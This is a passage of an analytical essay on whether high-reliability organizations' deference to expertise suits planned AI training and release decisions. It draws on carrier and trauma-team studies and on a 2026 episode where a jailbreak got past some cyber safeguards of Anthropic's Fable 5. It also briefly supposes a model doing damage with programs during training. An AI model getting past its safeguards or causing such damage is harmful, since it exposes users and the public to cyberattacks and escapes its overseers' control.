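# Deference to expertise in emergencies and in planned AI training and release decisions

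## Deference to expertise in high-reliability organizations

Deference to expertise is a principle for running hazardous technology. When trouble arises, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Researchers drew the principle from a small group of organizations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers, that do dangerous work under demanding conditions and very rarely fail badly. They call these high-reliability organizations (HROs). The principle has since spread to hospitals, fire services and banks. It also has an obvious appeal for companies that build advanced AI, where the people who understand a system best may not be the ones who decide what happens to it.

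But those companies make many of their most important decisions slowly, preparing for weeks or months before they start a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or release a model to the public. The people who first described the principle meant something narrower than the slogan suggests, and whether it suits such decisions depends a good deal on that original meaning.

### What the Berkeley researchers studied

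The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Roberts (2018), in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that their attention had been caught by a run of catastrophes, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, that seemed to be caused at least partly by how people had organized the work. The best-known theory of the time came from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that when the parts of a technology interact in complicated ways, with little slack between them, serious accidents are a normal outcome even when no one blunders.

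The Berkeley group instead looked for organizations that would be expected to fail but mostly had not. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

The carriers' reliability was the hardest to explain. Air traffic controllers and utility operators train for a long time, tend to stay in the job and work in stable teams. Controllers also keep wide margins, such as five miles between aircraft. A carrier has none of these advantages. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two ships, the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific. They found that the crews were young and largely inexperienced and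 turned over almost completely about every forty months, while half the officers left each year. Nobody aboard knew every task that a day's flying required, and much of the knowledge had never been written down.

Yet the ships performed well. For example, to catch a landing aircraft, crews must set four arresting-gear engines by hand to match that aircraft. By the Enterprise's 250,000th landing, in April 1987, its crews had made roughly a million such settings, and the records showed no aircraft lost because of a wrong one. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening in on the circuit at any moment, and the experienced ones listened for anything that did not fit the usual pattern.

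### Three modes of authority

La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini gave the group's explanation its best-known form in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). They argued that these organizations have three layered structures of authority, and that people move between them as conditions change.

In the routine mode, authority depends on rank, as the organization chart shows. People follow standard procedures, take orders from their superiors and report back to them. Much of ordinary life on an aircraft carrier or in a control center runs this way.

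The high-tempo mode takes over when the workload rises and events come closer together. Skill then counts for more than rank. On a carrier, chief petty officers with long service in one specialty advise commanders and guide lieutenants who formally outrank them. People talk more, check on each other more and argue more about what to do next. In air traffic control, each controller watches a section of airspace on radar. When one has more aircraft than they can comfortably handle, colleagues gather round the screen without waiting for an order. They help watch the traffic and point out conflicts that may be developing, and their relative grades matter little. When traffic thins out, they leave and the usual hierarchy resumes.

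The emergency mode differs from the other modes, and summaries of this work tend to omit it. When there is a fire on the flight deck, or another disaster that the organization has foreseen, people step into roles that were assigned long before and that they have drilled many times. They don't work out on the spot who the best expert is. The response still depends heavily on expertise, but mostly on that of the people who wrote and tested the drill in advance.

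What later writers called deference to expertise therefore belongs mainly to the high-tempo mode, when operations are busy and dangerous but have not become an emergency with rehearsed responses. An officer on an admiral's staff described something similar to Rochlin and colleagues. He saw the different ways of organizing as "overlays" that people lay over the formal structure for as long as a task needs them, and many officers changed roles numerous times in a single day of flying.

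### Stopping the deck and planning the next day

The most quoted example is the aircraft carrier flight deck. According to Rochlin and colleagues, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has the authority and the obligation, under the proper circumstances, to suspend flight operations immediately without first asking a superior. If the sailor had to ask, the aircraft would be gone by the time an officer had heard the case. Superiors may later review and even criticize the sailor's judgment, but they do not punish a mistaken halt, and they often publicly congratulate a sailor who turns out to be right.

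The sailor can stop a launch but not order one. This power does not rest on expertise in the usual sense. A new recruit may know less about naval aviation than anyone else on the ship and still be the only person who can see that somebody is standing in the wrong place. The recruit needs to know only that one fact at that moment, and acting on it is worth a pause of a few minutes.

Officers on the same ship plan the next day's flights differently. They have to weigh the mission against training needs, flying hours, maintenance, weapons loading and the difficulty of moving aircraft around a crowded deck. Officers from many units settle these trade-offs by continual argument, in person and by telephone. Each resists demands that would endanger his own unit or wear it down, while pressing the others for as much support as he can get. In the rare cases when they reach an impasse, they appeal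 to higher authority, and a superior gives an order.

Rochlin and colleagues describe planning, like flying, as fairly "flat" and collegial, but the decision doesn't simply go to whoever knows most. No single officer is the expert on tomorrow's flight schedule, because the question is how much maintenance to give up for how much training, and each officer knows one side of it. Their expertise gives them a say in the bargaining, and someone of higher rank decides whatever they can't settle. Everyone knows this, which probably helps them agree.

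The Navy lets a recruit halt the flight deck in seconds, but it was apparently much worse at accepting that a ship needed more training before it sailed when schedule and budget were at stake. One carrier in the study lost two weeks of its preparation period to save money. It had to finish its training during a demanding exercise at sea, where the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. The officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance. Rochlin and colleagues add that the Navy is a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit that it is not ready until things have gone badly wrong. This is a single episode, but it comes from the founding study of the field, and it suggests that the habit of deferring on deck did not spread by itself to slower decisions about the same ship.

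According to La Porte and Consolini, the high-tempo pattern depends on agreement on goals, nearly complete knowledge of how the technology behaves, and procedures that long use has tested. If everyone on deck wants the aircraft to return safely, the decision can go to whoever can see what is happening, and people can yield to one another without giving up anything they care about. If the technology is well understood, there is an expert to yield to. If the procedures have a long record, colleagues can quickly notice a departure from them and agree that it is one.

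There is some tension between "nearly complete knowledge" and the finding that nobody on a carrier knows every task. Both can be true if the knowledge is spread among thousands of people. That is the best explanation of why authority has to move around, since each problem has to reach someone on the ship who knows the answer.

Rochlin later added a condition that concerns values more than knowledge. Under the defining criteria that Roberts reproduces, an HRO cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and it avoids learning by trial and error for fear that its first error will leave no chance for another trial.

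### From field observations to a general principle

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick, who had joined the Berkeley group early on, and the management scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe turned these observations into a general principle. *Organizing for High Reliability*, a 1999 paper they wrote with David Obstfeld, reduced the field's case studies to five habits of mind. People in HROs are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, sensitive to operations and committed to resilience. The fifth habit, later called deference to expertise, appeared in the paper as "underspecification of structures", according to the Field Guide's online summary, also titled *Organizing for High Reliability*.

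The old name may be more accurate. It describes an organization that keeps some of its structure flexible so that a problem can reach someone who can deal with it. "Deference to expertise" sounds more like a duty that everyone owes to experts. A reader who sees only the newer name could easily conclude that HROs generally let experts make the decisions, which the Berkeley studies did not find.

Weick and Sutcliffe then presented the five principles to managers in a book, *Managing the Unexpected*, which has gone through three editions. The first edition, published in 2001, kept the limit to busy periods. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from that edition by Finland's transport agency, Traficom, describes hierarchy as loosening especially in periods of high tempo. The second edition (2007) states the principle without limiting it to particular times or kinds of decision. Weick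 and Sutcliffe write that decisions move to the front line and "authority migrates to the people with the most expertise, regardless of their rank." They still support the principle with a description of flight operations on aircraft carriers.

They also argue that the lessons apply to other organizations. People in HROs, they say, have to choose wisely under pressure, with too little information, while errors spread fast, "But whose environment isn't like this?" Every organization, in their view, has beliefs about its hazards, takes precautions against them, and accumulates small discrepancies that go unnoticed. This is a reasonable case for noticing trouble early but a weaker one for moving authority, since a company may be as exposed to surprises as an aircraft carrier and still have plenty of time to take a decision to the people accountable for it.

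In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe divide their principles into those that help anticipate the unexpected and those that help contain it, and they put deference to expertise in the second group. On this reading, the principle is a way of handling a problem that has already begun, so the grouping partly preserves a limit that the wording lost.

Weick and Sutcliffe's main example is the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico. In May 2000 a crew lit a fire on purpose to clear dry fuel from 300 acres of a national monument. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and did about a billion dollars of damage in and around Los Alamos. The man in charge of the burn, who could see the fire, called at three in the morning to ask for a fresh crew. A temporary dispatcher, who could not see it, would not approve one until a supervisor came in at seven. Weick and Sutcliffe see too little deference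 to expertise in the dispatcher's response.

The decision to burn at all was also flawed. The planner had rated the burn's complexity with the wrong scale, because somebody had posted that scale on the internet and none of five federal agencies had caught the mistake. The right scale would have rated the burn as too complex for him to lead. Weick and Sutcliffe discuss this error under the principle of reluctance to simplify, and they do not suggest that a better expert should have had authority over the plan. A second person checking the paperwork would have helped, but it is not obvious that a better expert would have, since the planner applied the scale he had correctly.

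Deferring to an expert can also make other people less watchful. At Cerro Grande, others may have relaxed their own watch after Paul Gleason, a legend among wildland firefighters, took charge, because they assumed he would catch whatever mattered. Weick and Sutcliffe call this only a remote possibility, but any organization that decides to trust its best person takes on this risk.

In the third edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) extend their examples to museum curators, fingerprint examiners and car makers, and say that the principles have become more relevant to everyday life outside large hazardous systems. Their opening case is Washington Mutual, an American savings bank that moved into risky mortgages despite its chief risk officer's warnings and failed in 2008. They present the bank as having ignored all five principles, so they are applying the principles,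 including deference to expertise, to deliberate choices that the bank's leaders made over several years rather than at high tempo.

However, the original limit survived in the field. When Roberts looked back over thirty years of work, she listed deference to expertise among the early findings, using wording she credits to a 2011 review by Chrysanthi Lekka. Decisions migrate to people with expertise "in emergencies and high-tempo operations", and during routine operations "decision making is hierarchical." This version combines La Porte and Consolini's emergency and high-tempo modes, but is otherwise close to what the Berkeley group reported. The principle is therefore now stated both with and without the limit, and the fieldwork supports the limited version.

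### How strong the evidence is

The Berkeley researchers relied on intensive case studies because they judged that questionnaires and formal interviews would be of little use before anyone knew what to ask about these organizations. That was probably the right choice for a first study, but the findings only describe what people did in three successful organizations. They cannot show how much any one practice contributed to the success.

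The central problem, which Roberts concedes, is that most research on high reliability "selects on the dependent variable". Researchers begin with organizations they believe are reliable and then list what they find inside. Testing whether deference to expertise prevents accidents would require comparing carriers that practise it with similar carriers that do not, and nobody has such a comparison. Newer analyses, which Weick and Sutcliffe cite, indicate that the three original organizations were all the best of their class. The practices could be the reason for that, or very good organizations could have the resources to adopt them.

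The researchers also knew little about the organizations' histories, so they could not always tell which practices still mattered and which were leftovers. Roberts illustrates this with an old story about an army gun crew. At each shot, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist closed, and nobody knew why until a First World War veteran explained that the stance dated from when someone had to hold the horses. The team studied parts of organizations, such as flight operations, rather than the whole navy or utility. Critics have also argued that carriers and air traffic control are simpler than they look. Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary.

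None of this casts much doubt on the basic observation that authority shifts. Several researchers watched it happen over long periods on working ships and in control rooms, and the people they watched recognized the description. It is still uncertain how much of the safety record these shifts explain.

### Trauma teams: expertise that moves up the hierarchy

A later study of hospital teams is a useful check because it looked closely at who takes charge and when. In *Dynamic Delegation*, Klein, Ziegert and colleagues (2006) studied the trauma center unit that receives patients straight from car crashes, shootings and falls. The paper gives the center a pseudonym, but Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. The researchers interviewed 33 staff members and spent about 250 hours watching the treatment of some 175 patients. Halfway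 through, they presented their tentative conclusions to a new group of interviewees. About 40 percent called them entirely accurate, and the rest suggested refinements.

The researchers began by asking who led the team, and the answers confused them. Most people named three leaders, in order of seniority: the attending surgeon, the fellow (a younger surgeon in an extra year of training), and the resident who admitted the patient. Only one of them actively led at any moment, and the role could change hands within minutes. In one case the attending surgeon came in, sat down about eight feet from the bed and began writing notes while the fellow ran the team. When the patient moaned, the surgeon got up, asked the fellow some questions, ordered tests and procedures, and sat back down.

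Klein and colleagues use the term "dynamic delegation" for the way senior doctors hand over the lead when a case is routine and take it back when the case is urgent or unfamiliar. The decision also depends on how much they trust the junior doctor, how confident they are that they could repair a junior's mistake, and how much they like control. The hierarchy stays fixed throughout, so a fellow can overrule a resident but not the reverse.

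Danger moves authority up the hierarchy in the trauma unit, while on the carrier's flight deck it can move authority all the way to the bottom. The same rule, deference to whoever knows most, could produce both patterns. In surgery, rank tracks training closely, so in a crisis the person who knows most is usually also the person in charge. On a carrier, officers rotate through jobs that chief petty officers have done for years, so the chiefs can know more than the officers who outrank them. Nurses in the trauma unit are in a similar position, because they rank below the residents but often know more. One surgeon told the researchers that nurses will tell a resident to stop, or go and fetch the attending. Klein and colleagues also point to research on firefighters in which authority moved away from formal rank when somebody lower down had better knowledge.

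The most suggestive comparison in Klein and colleagues' paper for decisions outside emergencies comes from an insurance company. Carrie Leana found in 1987 that supervisors there delegated less as decisions became more important, and more when they trusted an adjuster and the adjuster was competent. Important decisions stayed with senior people, much as they did in trauma care, even though the insurance decisions weren't emergencies. Klein and colleagues also doubt that dynamic delegation helps a team to learn together or to be creative. They cite research on heart surgery teams learning a new procedure, which found that it helped when leaders played down differences in status.

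The study has the same gap in its evidence about safety as the Berkeley work. It covers one center, a very good one, and Klein and colleagues say they cannot explain why some teams or leaders did better than others. Later accounts have been less careful. In *Doing No Harm*, Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick (2010) cite the study as showing that "the best leaders" used dynamic delegation, although Klein and colleagues never measured which leaders were best. They also cite a 2005 study by Seokhwa Yun and colleagues in which giving junior members more freedom led to more learning, with no loss of patient safety, in trauma cases of low to moderate severity.

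## How emergencies differ from planned decisions to train or release a model

The flight-deck crews and trauma doctors in these studies were responding to events that had already begun and could not be postponed, such as an aircraft coming in to land or a patient bleeding. AI companies face events of this kind too, for example when a service crashes or an outsider finds a way around a model's safeguards. These are operational anomalies, meaning unexpected events in a running system that call for a response within seconds, minutes or hours.

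A planned decision is one that an organization prepares over days or months and whose timing it largely controls. Examples include starting a training run and releasing a model, which means making it available to outsiders through a service or by publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

Emergencies allow less time than planned decisions, but speed alone doesn't explain why the Navy can let a recruit stop operations on a flight deck. Five other features of the situation help to explain it, and fast decisions don't always have them.

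### Six features

People who notice a problem may have to act on their own if harm would occur before they could reach whoever would normally decide. A flight crew may have seconds to act but need minutes to reach that person. A company that has three weeks and can assemble its leaders in an afternoon has no need to leave the choice to whoever is on the spot.

When people repeat a task and get quick feedback, it becomes clear whose judgment is good. Aircraft carriers, control centers and hospitals attempt roughly the same thing again and again, and their mistakes tend to show quickly. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives this as a main reason to doubt that the carriers' methods carry over to AI research. The essay suggests that designing new aircraft would be a closer parallel to AI research than flying them, though its author, who calls the piece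 rough notes, had not found anything on how designers manage it.

Reversibility means whether, and how easily, the organization can undo a choice. A crew can resume launches soon after a mistaken halt but can't recall an aircraft that has left the catapult. For AI models, reversibility depends largely on the form of release. A company can switch off a model it offers through a service, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point.

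People dealing with an outage agree on the goal as readily as a flight-deck crew does, since everyone wants the service back. But people deciding on a release have to weigh revenue and benefits to users against risks that may fall on people who never use the product, so colleagues who agree about every test result can still disagree about whether to release the model.

In an emergency on a flight deck, a single sailor may have all the relevant knowledge. Before a company releases a model, one team knows how the model performed in tests, another how attackers behave, and a third how well the company protects the weights. Nobody knows some of what matters, such as what millions of users will try.

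Finally, flight-deck crews bear much of the risk themselves. Engineers who misjudge a loss spike, a sudden rise in a model's error during training, waste the company's computing time, but if they misjudge a dangerous ability in a released model, people outside the company may be harmed. Because others bear that risk, the engineers have a weaker claim to decide alone how much of it is acceptable, though they are no worse at judging the facts.

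The table scores seven situations on these features, starting with those most like the flight deck. The scores are rough judgments, and companies will differ.

| Situation | Time available | Recurrence and feedback | Reversibility | Agreement on goals | Where the knowledge sits | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-deck hazard | Seconds | Daily work; result at once | High for a halt, none for a crash | Nearly complete | Whoever can see the hazard | Crew and pilots |
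| Service outage | Minutes to hours | Frequent; result within hours | High | High | Engineers on call | Customers and the company |
| Loss spike | Hours | Familiar; result within hours or days | High, from a saved copy | High | Engineers watching the run | The company |
| Start of a training run | Weeks to months | A few times a year for the largest; result after months | Medium: the company can stop but loses the money | Medium | Several teams | The company at first, the public later |
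| Use inside the company | Days to weeks | Each new model; harm may stay hidden | Medium: access is easy to cut, damage may remain | Medium | Research and security teams | Staff, the company and perhaps the public |
| Release through a service | Weeks to months | Every few weeks or months; some harm shows late | Medium: the model can come back, its past outputs cannot | Low | Many teams, partly outside the company | Users and the public |
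| Release of weights | Weeks to months | Varies by company; harm is hard to trace | Almost none | Low | Many teams, partly nobody | The public, in any country |

By these criteria, a loss spike resembles an emergency on a carrier's flight deck more than any other event specific to building AI does, but it also threatens outsiders the least. The decisions with the highest stakes for the public compare worst on nearly every feature that makes deference work on a carrier.

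### One training run from start to finish

These situations can all arise in the life of a single model. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) writes in a set of notes, *gw's Shortform*, that outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. An imaginary run of fourteen weeks serves as the example here.

Training a model is a planned decision, and the company spends months preparing for it. Researchers choose the data and the design and test them on small models, while other staff book the computing and work out how to protect the weights. Idle chips are expensive, which creates pressure to begin, but the company can start a week later if somebody raises a good objection.

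Deference to expertise fits an emergency during a training run about as well as it fits anything on an aircraft carrier. Suppose the loss jumps at two in the morning in the third week of a run. The engineers on shift can wait to see whether it settles, make the model learn in smaller steps, or go back to a copy saved before the spike and skip the data that seems to have caused it. A vice-president would probably know less about the choice than they do, and the run would waste computing time while they waited for an answer. If their first remedy fails, they can return to the saved copy and try another.

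In the ninth week, a test of a saved copy shows that the half-trained model is far better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems. Such a surprise is possible even when training goes smoothly. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. But a forecast of general strength doesn't show which particular abilities the model will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

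This discovery lies between an anomaly and a planned decision. If the model is only a file on the company's machines, nobody will come to harm in the next minute. But the ability may grow with each day of training, and the model is now more worth stealing. The few people who understand the test result may be fairly junior.

It makes sense to treat the pause and the restart as separate decisions. Whoever finds the ability can call a pause, much as the sailor can, because the engineers can resume from a saved copy and losing two days lengthens a fourteen-week run by only about 2 percent. Whether to resume, and with what extra security, is then a planned decision, because the pause gives people time to make it properly.

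A model that can already act could cause an emergency. During reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and developers may let them run programs. If a model starts doing damage with those programs, the engineers should cut its access immediately and call their managers afterwards.

When training ends, staff will want to use the model in their own work. This internal use is easy to overlook because it has no launch date and no customers. A few researchers try the model, then a few teams, and within a month the company may depend on it without anyone having decided that it should. Release is hard to do by accident because somebody has to choose a date, though that choice can create pressure.

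### Urgency that events impose and urgency a company creates

One way to tell where a deadline comes from is to ask what would happen to people outside the company if it did nothing by then. If criminals are using a model to attack a power grid, the damage grows by the hour. If a company plans to launch on Thursday because it expects a rival to launch on Friday, it may lose customers and publicity by missing that date, but the public would only get a new product a few days later.

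The older cases include both urgency imposed by events and urgency created by people's decisions. At Cerro Grande, people had to respond quickly to the escaped fire at three in the morning, but people had also chosen when to light it. The carrier's crew sailed without enough training because somebody who wanted to save money had left them too little time.

There is a case for giving authority to whoever is closest to the problem, even when the company set the deadline itself. An engineer who learns on Monday that the launch is on Thursday still faces a real deadline, and probably understands the remaining faults better than the executives do. Competitive pressure is also real, since a developer that always launches late could lose the income that pays for its safety research.

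Authority shifts in an emergency because time is short, but a company that set its own launch deadline can usually postpone it. Delay has drawbacks, though they are generally smaller than those of letting someone who knows only part of the situation approve a launch. If tight deadlines transferred authority, whoever set the deadlines could also choose who decides. A manager who expected the board to object would have a reason to schedule the launch for a day when the board couldn't meet. An engineer should still be able to hold the launch over a fault, but the deadline doesn't give the engineer any extra authority to approve it.

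A rushed launch can cause a genuine anomaly. If the servers fail an hour later, the engineers on call should take charge of them, even if the company's haste caused the failure.

A rival's release that forces a company to choose within two days is harder to classify. Although the company didn't pick the date, the urgency comes mostly from its own interest in keeping market share. The two days would be a real limit if the rival's model gave attackers a new ability and the company's unreleased model would help defenders repair their systems first, because delay could then hurt outsiders.

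Even so, two days is long enough for the accountable people to meet. In June 2026 the US government issued a formal order against Anthropic about a day after a first telephone call, and two cabinet members took part.

That order also followed a dispute that had built over weeks, which is another kind of case that does not fit the definitions neatly. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. Herrera and Nolan (2026) trace how the list grew in *The week that changed AI*. It began with 12 partners, and about 40 more American companies then joined. The government later approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic afterwards told officials that it had added about 50 more.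 One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

No single addition to that list was an emergency, and a person approving the next name had little reason to reopen the whole policy. Whether a slow-building hazard becomes an emergency depends on how much time remains when somebody notices it. If somebody notices early, the company has weeks to decide how long the list should be and who should be on it, but if nobody notices until a hostile government has access, the company faces an anomaly. An organization can therefore turn some emergencies into planned decisions by checking for slow-building problems on fixed dates, instead of waiting for an event bad enough to force a meeting.

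### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The release was planned. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to break those safeguards. A source close to the company said Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

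Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past some of its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

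The two sides disagree about how sudden this was. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking gave a similar account and said Anthropic had at first dismissed the report as "not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve the issue.

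At the time, the event looked like an operational anomaly, a possible fault in a running service that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people. If the technique had given those people the full hacking ability of Mythos, every hour would have mattered. Later tests showed that it hadn't. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same software flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other people can check it fairly easily. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the findings.

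Experts could probably have settled much of this on the Friday by trying the prompts on other models and comparing the answers. Anthropic says it told the government much the same thing that day. Instead, authority moved up to cabinet level. Authority also moves up in a trauma unit, from junior doctors to senior ones, but the senior doctors are usually better trained for the case. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the secretaries knew more about jailbreaks than the people who had tested the model, though they may have had expert advice in private. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, so some of the urgency may have predated the jailbreak.

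Stopping on weak evidence can still be right, for the same reason that the Navy accepts mistaken halts on deck. But a halt on deck lasts a few minutes, while the models stayed off for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by the Sunday, and the talks had reached an impasse by the Tuesday. Part of the remaining time went into an improved filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1.

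The June 12 order responded to a suspected anomaly, and a fair-minded official might have issued it. But keeping the controls in place for a second and third week was a planned decision. By then officials had time to hear evidence and say what would satisfy them, so the alarm of the first night can't justify anything they failed to do later.

The features other than time also counted against a quick decision by a few people. The government and Anthropic had been fighting since the winter over military use of Anthropic's models, so they agreed little on goals. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

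Anthropic conceded that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The last two scores estimate how quickly harm could follow, so they would help in judging whether an urgent response is necessary. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

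With OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, the government intervened before general release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that OpenAI showed officials its plans and, at their request, opened the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch, and no one who already had the model lost access. This was a planned decision, although OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and may not have felt free to refuse. The Center, a liberal policy institute, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to a president deciding such cases alone and in secret.

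The administration reportedly finished a general framework for new models in August but has not published it. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or even who has access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A company can spend months preparing a release and still receive a sudden order, because the secrecy keeps it from finding out beforehand what would trigger one.

### Whether faster research is shortening planned decisions

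If AI research keeps accelerating, the time available for planned decisions might become so short that they turn into emergencies. The most striking evidence of acceleration is the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for the research organization METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss is measured as log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code, which the models had not seen, and a lower value means better predictions. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. On this measure, OpenAI's models now improve roughly as much in one month as they used to in seven.

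How long this will last is uncertain. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once, so the steep part of the curve would be a period of catching up. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, but doubts it. Some broader measures of ability show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suspect that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. But the evidence for acceleration doesn't depend on the OpenAI data. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found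 strong evidence of it in three of four measures, and attributed it to models trained to reason at length.

None of these curves measures how long anyone spent on a decision. The loss could fall faster because companies release models more often, which leaves less time between decisions. It could also fall faster because each new model is a bigger improvement than the last. That leaves the time between decisions unchanged but makes past experience a poorer guide, so a company might need longer to test each model.

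Releases seem to come quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to the preview of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, which is four numbered steps in about 28 weeks, or one every seven weeks. New base models, the pretrained models that several releases may build on, seem to arrive more slowly. gw infers a gap of five or six months between the one OpenAI finished around March and the one behind GPT-6.2. Decisions to start the largest training runs may therefore come up only two or three times a year, while decisions to release come up much more often.

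A company on a seven-week release cycle can spend longer than seven weeks on each model, because it can prepare several at once. But the same testers and executives have more to judge, and some kinds of evidence arrive too late. Testers can spend four weeks trying to break a model's safeguards between two releases, but a three-month study of how people use the model would end after the next version was out and shortly before the one after that. Anthropic says that in the month before Fable's launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. That shows it took the problem seriously, and perhaps also that its ordinary staffing had not kept up with its models.

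Planned decisions are probably taking less time, but they still take weeks, and a company can reach everyone who should have a say in far less time. The shorter schedule leaves less time to gather evidence, and giving the decision to someone closer to the work would not produce that evidence any sooner.

A company can also slow down. When OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. By Kaplan's account, each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures but cautions that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a model could stay within a limit and still gain dangerous skills later in training. The proposal assumes that developers still control their own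 timing. A developer that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is presumably why Pachocki wants the limits to be common.

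## Is it a category error to apply the principle to planned decisions?

Flight-deck crews let whoever knows most take charge mainly because they have little time to decide. AI companies usually have weeks to decide whether to train or release a model, so that reason doesn't apply to them. Whether this makes it a category error to apply deference to expertise to their decisions depends on what "category error" means. People can use the term to make three charges, which need very different evidence.

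### Three charges

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the term "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and museums and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is the way those buildings and people are organized. A longer tour wouldn't help, because the question doesn't make sense.

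Deferring to expertise in a launch decision is not a category error. A company could adopt a rule that its head of safety testing decides every release. The rule might be foolish, but employees would understand it, and outsiders could check whether the company followed it.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making AI systems more reliable, comes closer to Ryle's mistake. Its system runs the same step several times and combines the answers by consensus. The paper lists this as deference to expertise because the consensus pools several "expert" opinions. But these AI workers have no ranks that knowledge could override, and pooling everyone's answers is nearly the opposite of finding the one member who knows best.

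Unsupported transfer is a more modest charge than category error. The rule makes sense in its new setting, but the reasons that supported it in the old one are missing. For example, an ambulance driver may run a red light with a dying patient in the back, but not when taking the empty ambulance to a car wash.

Anyone who calls the principle bad advice is making the stronger claim that companies would get worse outcomes if experts decided on launches than if executives or a board did. Establishing that would require comparing companies that let experts decide with similar companies that don't, and nobody has made such a comparison even for aircraft carriers.

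The available evidence could support the charge that the principle has been extended from emergencies to planned decisions without justification, since that charge requires only a careful comparison of the two settings. The evidence also gives some reason to suspect that the principle is bad advice for particular planned decisions, but it can't show that the advice is bad in general.

### The argument in four steps

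The case for calling the transfer unsupported runs as follows:

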